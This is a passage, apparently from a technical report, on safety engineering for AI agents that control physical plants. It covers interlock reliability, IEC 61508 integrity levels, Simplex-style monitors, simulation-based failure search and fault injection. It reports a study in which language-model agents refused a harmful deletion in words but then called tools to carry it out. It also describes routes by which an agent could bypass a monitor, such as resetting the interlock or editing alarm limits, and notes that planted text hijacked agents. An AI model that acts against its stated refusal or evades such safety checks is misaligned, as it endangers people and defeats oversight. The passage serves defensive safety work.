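| Unsafe commands with a common cause | Interlock fails 1 in 100 | Interlock fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 1% | 101 years | 182 years |
| 5% | 34 years | 39 years |

With a 5% common cause, an interlock ten times as reliable adds only five years. A second gauge would probably help more. The 5% is assumed for this example, and a plant would have to find its own figure by tracing which sensors, power supplies, networks, software and maintenance staff the layers share. Under attack, that figure could be close to 100%, because an intruder who can disable the interlock will do so before manipulating the agent.

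The simple product is also invalid when demands are frequent. Many interlock failures go unnoticed until the next inspection or emergency. An interlock that fails once in 50 years on average and is inspected every year stays broken for about six months each time. It is therefore out of order 1% of the time, which is one way to arrive at a figure of one failure in 100 demands.

An engineer needs to know how an interlock fails as well as how often. If the agent makes an unsafe command every week, perhaps because the most profitable operating point lies close to the limit, multiplying that rate by the interlock's 1% average chance of failure predicts an accident every two years. But the interlock works for 50 years on average before it breaks, and the first accident comes within about a week of that, so the true rate is about one accident in 50 years. The yearly inspection hardly matters because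 the accident nearly always comes first. If the interlock instead had a separate 1% chance of sticking each time it was needed, weekly unsafe commands would cause an accident every two years.

The international standard IEC 61508, on the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, therefore uses different measures for different demand rates. Up to one demand a year, it uses the average probability of failure on demand. Above that, or for protection that works continuously, it uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade from 1 to 4 on these scales:

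| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The grade applies to a complete safety function, such as "close the inlet before the tank overflows", including its sensor, logic and valve. It also sets requirements for how engineers design and check the function, because a calculated hardware failure rate leaves out software mistakes. An operator who replaces a steady conventional controller with an agent that triggers the interlock every week may have moved the function from the first scale to the second without changing the function itself.

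### What the proof takes for granted

Every Simplex proof relies on a model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues point out that real systems rarely, if ever, follow their models exactly, and that a large enough deviation invalidates the guarantee. The tank's 191.5 cm figure depends on the inlet never exceeding 0.5 cm per second. If someone installs a larger pump that exceeds this rate, the proof no longer applies to the tank. If the shut-off valve leaks and nothing drains the tank, no level is recoverable, because the water keeps rising even with the valve shut.

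Engineers can allow for uncertainty by proving safety for every disturbance up to a stated size. This makes the proof more realistic but leaves the agent less room to operate. Someone still has to choose that size, and trials on the equipment have to confirm that the valve closes in the time assumed.

The monitor also needs accurate measurements. Even a perfect switching rule will fail if the gauge reads 150 cm when the water is at 195 cm. The input manager in ASTM's standard can compare independent measurements with a model of how they should move together. In the tank, a level reading that stays constant while the flow meter shows water coming in would reveal the stuck gauge. The designer must also decide what the system does when the data are unreliable. The F-16 system doesn't act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a bad navigation signal could make it roll the aircraft upside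 down and pull into the ground. For most tanks, it is better to act and close the inlet, because closing it needlessly does little harm.

The safety controller also needs to be independent of the agent inside the computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module execute correctly. An agent running on the same machine could use up the processor time the monitor needs or overwrite its settings. Hobbs and colleagues discuss the question of "who checks the checker", which supporters of Simplex answer by keeping the switching logic and recovery actions simple enough to verify. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers, and they advise against it when a simple controller could do the whole job.

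### Hazards that resist specification

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued for extending this style of proof to AI more broadly. Their proposal combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may bound the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. Such a guarantee would cover situations nobody thought to test, and a regulator could check it without trusting the developer.

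The Simplex tank is a small example of the same plan, with a fill rate as its world model and "below 200 cm" as its specification. The main objection to the larger programme is that many hazards can't be specified with a number like this. Hobbs and colleagues quote a source that calls specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous aerospace systems, even though aerospace engineers have decades of experience writing requirements.

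Pressure, temperature, speed and level in industrial equipment have known limits, and for those hazards the argument for proof is strong. Other hazards depend on meaning or context. Separate limits on two dosing pumps don't prevent an agent from mixing chemicals that react with each other. An engineer has to know about the reaction and write a rule for that pair. A robot that must not hit people needs a monitor that can tell where people are, and if the monitor uses a learned vision model, it has the same problem as the agent it is supposed to check. Designers can sometimes substitute a cruder rule, such as stopping the arm whenever anything crosses a light curtain, though this causes more unnecessary stops. A proof therefore covers only a list of hazards, and the operator needs other evidence that the list is complete.

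### Language-model agents

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, argue that language-model agents need a Simplex-style supervisor because what they say does not reliably predict what they do. They gave seven models, including the now dated GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four office tasks with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". When the models went straight from a brief plan to using tools, six refused in words, but four of those six called tools anyway. In one run, an agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the database several times and then tried to run code that would remove the record.

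Some agents also got stuck. One that was asked for the average profit in a file calculated it correctly, then repeated the calculation until it reached the turn limit.

Yu and colleagues propose a layer between the model and its tools that blocks calls contradicting what the agent has declared, keeps its own record of what has happened, and can end the run. They tested the checking logic only on recorded runs, where it flagged every identified case of an agent drifting from refusal to unsafe action before anything changed. This is weak evidence because the logic came from the same program that had scored the runs. The study also had only one harmless task for detecting false alarms, no repeated runs, and no attacker trying to evade the checks. Yu and colleagues call adapting such safety methods to language-driven controllers an open question.

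The proposed layer has a monitor and an off switch, but no safety controller and no set of recoverable states, both of which the Simplex proof depends on. Ending a run therefore doesn't by itself bring physical equipment to a safe state.

A plant can avoid much of the difficulty by placing the monitor at the controller, where the agent's requests arrive as numerical commands. The tank monitor's decision then doesn't depend on why the agent wants more water or how cautiously it worded the request. The monitor also catches a series of individually harmless steps, because it checks their combined effect on the water level. This works only if every command passes through the monitor. An agent that can also edit the PLC's program, change an alarm limit or reset the interlock can bypass the switching rule, so engineers have to close those routes before the proof applies to the plant.

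## Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation can reveal hazards that engineers left out of a proof. It can run an agent through thousands of situations without risk, and a search program can pick those most likely to make the agent fail.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement. The simulator contains the system under test and its environment. The search program controls the disturbances, meaning anything in the environment that can vary, such as sensor noise, wind or other drivers. It treats the system as a black box, using only its observed behavior, so the same method works for a neural network, a language-model agent or a conventional controller. Testers can use the method to find any failure, find the most likely one, or estimate how often failures happen.

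### Driving a score below zero

Engineers call the search for any failure falsification. Random trials do this badly when failures are rare, because a run that ends safely gives no hint about what to try next. A robustness score provides the hint by measuring how close each run came to breaking a rule. For a reactor that must stay below 90 °C, the score is the smallest margin during the run:

$$\rho = \min_t\,\bigl(90 - T(t)\bigr)$$

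A run that peaks at 71 °C scores 19, one that peaks at 84 °C scores 6, and one that peaks at 93 °C scores −3, which is a failure. The search program alters the disturbances in the run that scored 6, keeps the changes that lower the score, and continues until the score drops below zero or the computing budget runs out.

A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. Warmer feed water might bring the reactor to 88 °C and no further, while the real failure occurs only with cool feed water followed by a slow pump. Simulated annealing, a common method, sometimes accepts a worse run so that it can escape such dead ends. Evolutionary methods combine the best earlier runs, and tree searches extend promising partial runs. Corso and colleagues describe a tree search that starts with extreme, long-lasting disturbances, because these are more likely to break a system, and then tries shorter,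 milder ones.

When a safety rule combines several variables, differences in their scale can skew the search. For example, two aircraft might have to stay either 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically. The score at each moment is the larger of the two margins, since either separation is enough. But horizontal distances are usually much larger numbers, so the search may focus mostly on them. Testers can rescale the variables if they know the range of each.

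The number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible disturbances each minute, there are $10^{60}$ possible hour-long runs, so a search that finds no failures doesn't show that none exist. Testers can measure how evenly their runs cover the possible disturbances and stop when more runs barely improve the coverage. This measure doesn't account for disturbances missing from the simulator.

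Because the output of language-model agents is partly random, testers can repeat each run and use the average or worst score, but ten repetitions make the search take ten times as much computation.

### Looking for likely failures

Falsification can produce failures that nobody needs to fix. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no self-driving system could avoid the crash. Their method looks for the most likely path to a failure instead. If $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ when the simulation is in state $s_t$, the search maximises

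$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{over runs that end in a failure}$$

A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances but can't change the system under test. Its reward at each step is $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which is higher for common disturbances than for rare ones. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely run gets the highest total reward. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, so a near miss scores better than a wide one.

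Suppose the reactor overheats if its gauge errors add up to six standard deviations over six readings, and the errors follow a normal distribution. One error of six standard deviations would be enough, and so would six errors of one. The log-likelihoods differ by

$$\frac{6^2}{2} - 6\times\frac{1^2}{2} = 15$$

so the six small errors are $e^{15}$, or about 3 million, times as likely. The search would therefore report a gauge that reads slightly low six times in a row, which an engineer would recognise as drift, instead of one absurd reading.

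The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, but a drifting gauge errs in the same direction every time, so their model underestimates the likelihood of drift. Likelihood also doesn't reliably predict deliberate attacks, since an attacker can choose an improbable disturbance. To search for failures caused by attacks, testers can drop the likelihood term and go back to falsification.

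Lee and colleagues used their method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They couldn't read the prototypes' internal state, so they searched over the simulator's random seeds instead of the disturbances. Replaying the seeds reproduced each failure exactly. For a language-model agent on a supplier's server, exact replay works only if testers can also fix the agent's randomness.

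They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor in parallel simulations, looking for likely situations in which the new system failed and the old one didn't. A plant operator could do the same after a supplier updates an agent's model, to look for failures that the update introduced.

The original reward treats all failures as equally severe. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) rewards severity as well as likelihood, which seems a better fit for a plant where some failures spoil a batch and others injure people.

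### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Finding a failure doesn't tell an operator how often it will happen. The obvious way to find out is to draw disturbances at their natural frequencies, run the simulation $N$ times and count the failures. If the true probability is $p$, the relative standard error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

An error of 10% therefore requires $Np=100$, or about 100 failures. If the failure happens once in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs. At a minute per run, one computer would need about 190 years. Getting within 10% at 95% confidence takes nearly four times as many runs.

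Importance sampling makes failures common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws each sequence of disturbances $x_i$ from an artificial distribution $q$ instead of the natural distribution $p$, and weights each failure by the ratio of the two:

$$\hat P_{fail} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ causes a failure}\}$$

Suppose a reactor overheats only if its pump slows and its gauge sticks in the same run. Each fault happens independently in one run in 1,000, so the reactor overheats in one run in a million. The tester makes each fault happen independently in half of the runs, so about a quarter of the runs fail, and gives each failure a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or 4 in a million. Multiplying that weight by the fraction of runs that fail gives an estimate of about one in a million, and 300 runs are enough for a standard error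 of 10% of that probability.

But the tester had to know which faults to make common. Suppose a jammed valve can also overheat the reactor by itself, and jams in two runs in a million, so the true failure probability is three in a million. If the tester leaves jams at their natural frequency, 300 runs will almost certainly include none, and the estimate will stay at one in a million with a reassuringly small calculated error. If a jam occurred in a run without the other faults, that run would get a weight of about 4, a million times that of the others, and the estimate would jump to more than 1 in 100. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a warning that the artificial distribution is bad, but the tester would see this warning only if one of the runs happened to include the missing failure.

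Several methods learn a good distribution from the runs themselves. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If one run in ten gets within 15 degrees of the limit, one in ten of those gets within 12, and so on for six levels, the failure probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The tester only has to estimate probabilities of about one in ten. Another approach starts with earlier, less safe versions of the same learned system, which fail more often but in related ways. This could suit AI agents well, because developers often keep versions from partway through training.

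Failures remain difficult to find in long sequences of decisions because the best disturbance to try next depends on how the run has gone so far. Dynamic programming can calculate this disturbance only for problems with few distinct states, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

### Accelerated driving tests

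*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to self-driving cars. The simulated car drove in traffic that behaved like recorded human drivers most of the time, but at selected moments a neural network made one of the other vehicles do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Training this network was hard because most moments of driving provide no information about crashes. In one comparison, the network failed to learn to cause crashes from the full data, but succeeded when Feng and colleagues discarded the 99.3% of time steps in which nothing critical was happening.

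On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 3 in 1,000 accelerated runs, compared with 1.6 in 10 million ordinary ones. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary runs but 91,000 accelerated ones, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was smaller for longer trips, about 940-fold for 25 km.

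They then drove a real car on two test tracks and added virtual traffic to what it perceived. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Ordinary testing would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million runs, respectively. Nobody can drive that many, so the estimates can't be checked against ordinary test results.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match, on average, what the ordinary traffic simulation would give. This doesn't show that the simulation matches real roads. The researchers varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather, so the estimates wouldn't reflect a camera that fails in fog.

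### Robots in edited photographs and generated video

Simulating a robot that works from camera images is harder, because the simulator has to produce pictures realistic enough for the robot's model. Building such a simulator for a new workplace can take months. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried using image and video generators instead.

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) took images that a robot arm's cameras had recorded under normal conditions and had an image generator change one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the colour of the table or whether a person stood nearby. They then used the robot's own neural network to measure how much each edited image differed from the network's training images. The predicted success rate is $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of edited images whose difference exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold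 so that this formula gave the correct rate under normal conditions, about 65%.

To check the predictions, they recreated 12 such changes and ran more than 500 trials on the real arm, using two different control models. The rank correlation between predicted and real results was 0.8 for the first model and 0.7 for the second, where 1 means a perfect ranking. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first model and 19 for the second. With about 20 trials per change, chance alone would account for an average error of up to about 9 points, so this experiment could hardly have shown a smaller error for the first model, but the second model's error is too large to be explained by chance alone.

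Some weaknesses were hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one model's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations for each of the three changes predicted to reduce success the most, then retrained the model. It succeeded two to seven times as often under those conditions.

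This method evaluates only the first image of each task, without simulating any movement. It can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object. It also predicts whether the robot will finish the task, which is different from whether it will hurt someone. An arm may miss a block without harming anyone, or crush a hand on its way to grabbing the block.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, went further by generating the whole task as video. As the world model, they used Veo 2, Google's video generator, which they trained on robot recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's next planned positions. The robot's model uses the predicted images to plan its next movement, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the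 robot succeeded.

The team compared the videos with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of the control model and five tasks. The success rates predicted from the videos ranked the versions accurately but were too low. For the strongest version, the team also predicted the effect of changing the background, adding small or large toys as distractions, or replacing the object to be moved. These predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with real success rates, though it was calculated from only a handful of points, one for each kind of change. The videos were less useful for comparing versions on unfamiliar objects, because every version did badly.

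A simulator that ranks models correctly may still be little help in measuring a success rate, because that requires it to match reality on individual trials, which a correlation between averages doesn't show. Testers can correct the simulated success rate by running the same tasks in simulation and reality and adding the average difference, real minus simulated. Suppose a robot succeeds in 72 of 100 real trials, which gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. If the simulator gets 25 of those trials wrong, including 21 where it predicts failure but the robot succeeds, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.7 points, which is no better than using the real trials alone. If it gets only 5 wrong, all by predicting failure, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, as if the testers had run four times as many real trials.

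The team also searched for unsafe behaviour. A language model proposed scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, and kept only those where a robot would need both the image and the words to act safely. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand on the way. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The real robot did the same when the team staged both scenes with props. These examples show that the method can find real hazards, but the team does not report how often predicted hazards turned out to be real or how many real hazards the videos missed.

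Google's models helped to propose the scenes, edit the images and generate the video, and the robot's control model is also Google's. If these models share a weakness, such as not recognising a particular chemical bottle as dangerous, the test may never include the hazard that the robot would mishandle. Human safety engineers, or models from another developer, could add scenes to reduce this risk. Choromanski and colleagues also mention similar work by Wayve, a self-driving car company.

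### Where simulators mislead

Any simulator leaves out some physics. In one of the generated videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was holding something else, and Choromanski and colleagues say contact with small objects is still hard to simulate. Video also contains no force data, so it can show a gripper touching a hand but not whether the contact would bruise or break it. A simulated plant may omit the deposits that slowly narrow a pipe, or have valves that always open as far as the controller commands.

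Sensor models cause similar problems. Majumdar and colleagues found that their image editor changed the lighting without changing the shadows, and drew a new object differently for each of the robot's two cameras. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) lists more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians as further work. No search will find the failure that a stuck gauge causes if the simulated gauge has random noise but never sticks.

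Simulators also produce failures that can't happen in reality. A search program is especially likely to find them because it looks for whatever lowers the score, and exploiting an error in the model may be the easiest way to do that. For example, if a reactor model miscalculates heat at very low flow, the search will probably end up at very low flow. These false failures waste engineers' time, but engineers can identify them by trying to repeat them on equipment or by checking them with hand calculations. Real failures that the simulator can't produce are more dangerous because nothing draws attention to them.

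### Checking a digital twin against the plant

Unlike a general simulator, a digital twin copies a specific plant, so engineers can compare the two. They feed the twin the commands and conditions from a past day and check whether it reproduces the temperatures, pressures and flows recorded that day. The day must be one that nobody used to tune the twin, and the twin must run without corrections during the check. Many twins used for monitoring update themselves from live measurements every few seconds, which can make a poor model look accurate. In a failure search, the twin may have to predict an hour ahead with no measurements to correct it.

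Testers should account for the size of the twin's errors when interpreting the robustness score. If the twin's peak temperature is wrong by up to 3 °C, a run with a score of 2 may be a failure in the real reactor, so testers should count a run as safe only if it scores above 3.

That margin holds only for conditions like those in the records. Operators have spent years keeping the plant away from dangerous conditions, so a failure search tests the twin where it has the least data. Engineers can add records of start-ups, shutdowns and past upsets, or change one input at a time on the real plant within safe limits. Outside the conditions these data cover, a twin built on physical laws such as heat balance is probably more trustworthy than one fitted only to past data. The agent may also leave the recorded range, for example by adjusting a valve every ten seconds when human operators moved it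 twice a day.

Timing needs a separate check. Many simulators pause while they wait for a command, which hides the delay that a slow agent would cause in the plant. The twin's clock has to keep running while the agent decides, and its readings have to arrive with the same delay and at the same rate as the plant's.

Engineers need to repeat these comparisons after replacing a pump or changing a raw material, because the twin may no longer match the plant. They can also use the twin for fault injection, or connect it to real controllers in a hardware-in-the-loop test. Before relying on simulated passes, they should repeat a sample on the equipment, including some that came closest to failing and can be staged safely.

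## Fault injection experiments

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break one part of a system and record the response. Unlike a search program, they decide beforehand what will break, where and when, so they can test something specific, such as whether an agent and its safeguards can cope with a thermometer whose readings slowly become less accurate.

### Running a campaign

A campaign is a planned series of these experiments. Each experiment needs a type of fault, a place and a time. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) lists eight types of sensor fault for testing car software. In the table, $h(t)$ is the correct signal, and the examples apply each fault to the thermometer of a reactor that must stay below 90 °C.

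| Fault | Signal the controller receives | Reactor thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | $h(t)+b$ | Always reads 3 °C low |
| Gain | $g\cdot h(t)$ | Always reads 5% low |
| Stuck | $b$ | Stays at 71 °C |
| Delay | $h(t-\tau)$ | Shows the temperature of a minute ago |
| Noise | $h(t)+n(t)$ | Jumps around the true value |
| Spike | $h(t)+s(t)$ | Briefly shows 150 °C |
| Packet loss | $h(t)$ with probability $p$, otherwise zero or nothing | Some readings never arrive |
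| Drift | $h(t)+d(t)$ | Reads another 0.1 °C lower every hour |

Drift is especially hard to notice because each reading looks plausible. Suppose an agent adjusts the heating to keep the displayed temperature at 84 °C, and after 60 hours the thermometer reads 6 °C low. The reactor is then at 90 °C, but the display still shows 84 °C. At that rate, a one-hour test would introduce an error of only 0.1 °C, and the agent would pass. Testers can speed the drift up, but then an alarm for sudden changes might detect a fault that it would miss in the plant. Simulating the full 60 hours is safer, as is starting the run with the thermometer already several degrees off.

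The effect of a fault also depends on when it is injected. A heating valve that jams open does little harm while the reactor is cold, but can overheat the reactor within minutes when it is already near its temperature limit. Engineers therefore usually inject faults at different stages of operation.

Before injecting a fault, the engineers run the normal workload and record it as a reference, which Abboush and colleagues call the golden run. If the reactor overheats even in the golden run, the engineers can't attribute overheating in a later run to the thermometer. A language-model agent can act differently each time, so it needs several golden runs.

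The engineers then repeat the workload with the fault and confirm that the fault took effect, since sending the injection command doesn't guarantee that it did. A thermometer stuck at 71 °C causes no error while the reactor is at 71 °C, and a fault planned for the tenth minute never happens if the agent stops in the eighth minute.

For each run, testers record the sensor readings, the agent's commands, the true state of the process, and the time at which each alarm or interlock acted. These records show whether the system responded within the process safety time and which part of it protected the equipment. If the interlock prevented a bad command from damaging the reactor, the system handled the fault safely even though the agent did not.

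### Estimating coverage

Coverage is the share of faults that the system handles safely, counting only faults that took effect:

$$C=\frac{N_{safe}}{N_{effective}}$$

If 60 faults took effect and the system handled 57 of them safely, the estimated coverage is $57/60$, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99%, so the true share of unsafe responses could be as high as 1 in 7. To claim at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence, the engineers would need 299 faults to take effect without an unsafe response.

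Counting faults that never took effect as handled safely can inflate the estimate. If the engineers had scheduled 100 faults and 40 of them had done nothing, counting those 40 would have raised the estimate from 95% to 97%.

The mix of faults matters even more. Suppose the 60 runs covered six types of fault, ten times each, and all three unsafe responses came from drift. Coverage is then 70% for drift and 100% for everything else. If drift makes up half the faults that actually occur in the plant, the coverage the operator can expect is

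$$0.5\times 0.70+0.5\times 1.00=0.85$$

Ten runs are too few to give a precise estimate for drift alone, because a result of 7 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. An operator worried about one particular fault should therefore give it more runs than the others.

Fault injection started in dependable computing. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) describes early tools that imitated hardware faults by changing the contents of a computer's processor and memory. Later tools disturbed network traffic or made parts of distributed software fail. In chaos engineering, companies inject controlled faults into services that customers are using. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, recommends fault injection during system integration and testing. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, Abboush and colleagues connected a real control unit to a simulated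 car and injected faults by altering the signals on the network between them, without changing the system under test.

### Completing the task but breaking a safety rule

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fault injection campaign on simulated two-armed robots performing six tasks, such as opening a microwave, putting a container on a plate and handing a block from one arm to the other. They tested two learned control models. Both take camera images and joint positions as input, and one also takes a written instruction.

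The campaign used eight faults:

- hiding the target object from the camera
- deleting the target from the instruction
- swapping two roles in the instruction
- moving an object
- changing an object's friction
- overriding a gripper command
- delaying one arm's commands
- changing when one arm lets go during a handover

The instruction faults apply only to the model that reads instructions, and the handover fault applies to only one task, so 74 combinations of task, model and fault remain.

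Tian and colleagues checked the records for proof that each fault had taken effect, then checked whether the robot had encountered the hazard that the fault was supposed to create. For example, a changed handover setting creates no hazard if the run ends before the handover. In a preliminary experiment, all 1,600 injected faults took effect, but only 1,230 runs reached the hazard. The robot broke no safety rule in 531 of those, for a coverage of 43%. The 370 runs that did not reach the hazard failed for ordinary reasons, and counting them as safe would have raised coverage to 56%.

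The main experiment included 600 tests over five rounds. Of these, 515 produced valid evidence, covering 63 of the 74 combinations in each round. The robot broke a safety rule in 182 of the 515 runs, and in 82 of those it also completed its task. Anyone who scored only task success would have passed those 82 runs, which were 45% of the runs with a violation.

In one example, Tian and colleagues changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container in the wrong place, which broke a rule, but later got it onto the plate, so the simulator reported success. A release breaks the rule if it is more than 5 cm to the side of the plate's centre or more than 3 cm too high or low. The published totals don't grade violations by severity, although this mistake is trivial with an empty container and serious with an open beaker of acid.

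None of the 600 fault-free runs counted as a safety failure. Tian and colleagues count a run as a safety failure only if the robot encounters an injected hazard, and fault-free runs contain none, so this result doesn't show that the robots are safe when there are no faults.

An operator should treat the 11 combinations without valid evidence as untested. They probably involve the gripper override, which was the only fault with invalid results in a breakdown of three experiments by fault type. Almost a third of its records were invalid.

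Tests chosen at random from the valid options covered 53 to 59 combinations per round, fewer than EAST's systematic selection, but revealed 39 distinct patterns of unsafe behaviour compared with EAST's 27. A plant operator could reasonably use both methods, running one planned test for each combination and choosing the remaining tests at random.

In the reactor with the drifting thermometer, a batch could meet its quality target even though the temperature had been above 90 °C for ten minutes. Testers therefore have to check the limit throughout the run. They need to use the simulator's true temperature or a separate reference thermometer, because the drifting one would never show a violation.

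### A safe stop that counts as a failure

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, found the reverse mismatch, in which a system behaved safely but scored badly. A simulated arm had to pick up a red block and place it in a marked zone. Either the language model Llama 3 or a conventional scripted program planned the movements, and both faced the same starting positions, random seeds and fault settings. Each completed 75 runs: 10 without a fault, 15 with each of four faults, and 5 with two faults at once.

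| Fault | Scripted planner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delayed view of the block | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Slipping grip | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Targets shifted out of reach | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Delayed view and slipping grip | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Corrupted plan | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All runs | 48 of 75 (64%) | 33 of 75 (44%) |

The entire difference comes from the corrupted plans. The language model writes its plan as text, and the fault damaged that text. A validator rejected every damaged plan and replaced it with an empty one, so the arm didn't move and the run counted as a task failure. The scripted planner passes its plan to the controller without converting it to text, so it never received this fault, and its 15 successes were effectively fault-free runs. Without the corrupted plans, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs (55%).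 Joy concludes that the gap reflects the text format rather than poor reasoning by the language model.

A validator should reject a damaged plan if standing still is safe. A task-success score counts the 82 unsafe runs in EAST as passes and these 15 safe stops as failures. An operator who ranked agents by that score might choose one that carries out damaged plans.

The two planners also differed in safety, despite the equal 55%. When the fault shifted the arm's targets out of reach, both planners failed every run, but safety violations occurred with the language model at all three strengths of the fault and with the scripted planner only at the highest.

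Alpha is a small study of one task and one small, now dated model, with five runs at each strength of each fault. When the targets were out of reach, all five runs at each strength put the block in the same place to the millimetre, so they provide little more evidence than one run would.

The injected faults didn't always match their settings. Joy requested delays of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds but reports that all three came out as half a second, because the simulator had no older images of the scene to return. Every delayed run succeeded because the block moved only 2.5 cm in that time, which the gripper could tolerate. The fault that corrupted plans was probably stronger than its weakest setting implied. By Joy's formula, that setting should damage about 46% of plans, yet all five runs failed, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent.

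Alpha's validator wouldn't help with the drifting thermometer, because a plan based on a reading that is 6 °C too low is still well-formed. A fallback that relied on the same thermometer wouldn't help either.

### Corrupted model weights

Bits stored in computer memory occasionally flip by accident. Error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not always two at once. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested how such double errors affect language-model agents. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight (a number the model learned in training) and left the error in place for the whole run. The study covered 218 tasks and 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 of which contained a fault.

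On a smart-home benchmark, in which the model turns requests into device commands, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but average output length grew by 51%. Nearly all the extra output came from runs in which the model repeated one token (a piece of text) until it hit a length limit. In a plant, the controller would receive the command late or not at all, which a timeout can detect.

Other errors produced malformed tool calls. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, agents still completed 3% to 26% of the tasks in which this happened, depending on the model. They recovered by noticing that nothing had changed, or by comparing their call with the required format, and then trying again. Agents never recovered from endless repetition.

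A few runs produced fluent, correctly formatted commands with the wrong content, such as a misread number. Rubey and colleagues give examples but do not say how common these are. Such a command has the same effect on the reactor as one based on a drifting thermometer, so an independent temperature limit protects against both. However, reloading the model removes a corrupted weight but does not correct the thermometer's error.

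Averages over random faults can hide a dangerous one. Random bit flips barely changed how often planted text hijacked the agents. But when Rubey and colleagues took one flip that had let such an attack through and repeated it across the whole benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 31% to 43%. The agent completed its ordinary tasks as well as before, so a routine performance check wouldn't have revealed the fault.

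The study involved no physical equipment and doesn't estimate how often such faults occur. Without that rate, an operator can't decide how much corrupted weights should count relative to sensor drift in a coverage estimate. Drift is probably more common in most plants.

### Open errors and silently wrong data

Language-model agents receive sensor readings through tools, which can fail with or without obvious signs. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) built a program that records an agent's tool responses during a normal run, then repeats the run with one response altered. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each type of fault. To pass, an agent generally had to acknowledge the problem instead of inventing an answer or presenting bad data as reliable.

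The table shows the average number of scenarios, out of ten, that the five agents passed for the eight faults that don't involve an attack. The last two columns come from a separate experiment on the weakest agent, with and without software that automatically retries failed calls.

| Fault in the tool's response | Average of five agents | Weakest agent | Weakest agent with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
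| Timeout | 8.6 | 3 | 10 |
| Error message | 9.4 | 5 | 10 |
| Permission denied | 8.8 | 3 | 10 |
| Renamed or missing field | 10.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated value | 5.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Conflicting values | 5.2 | 6 | 7 |
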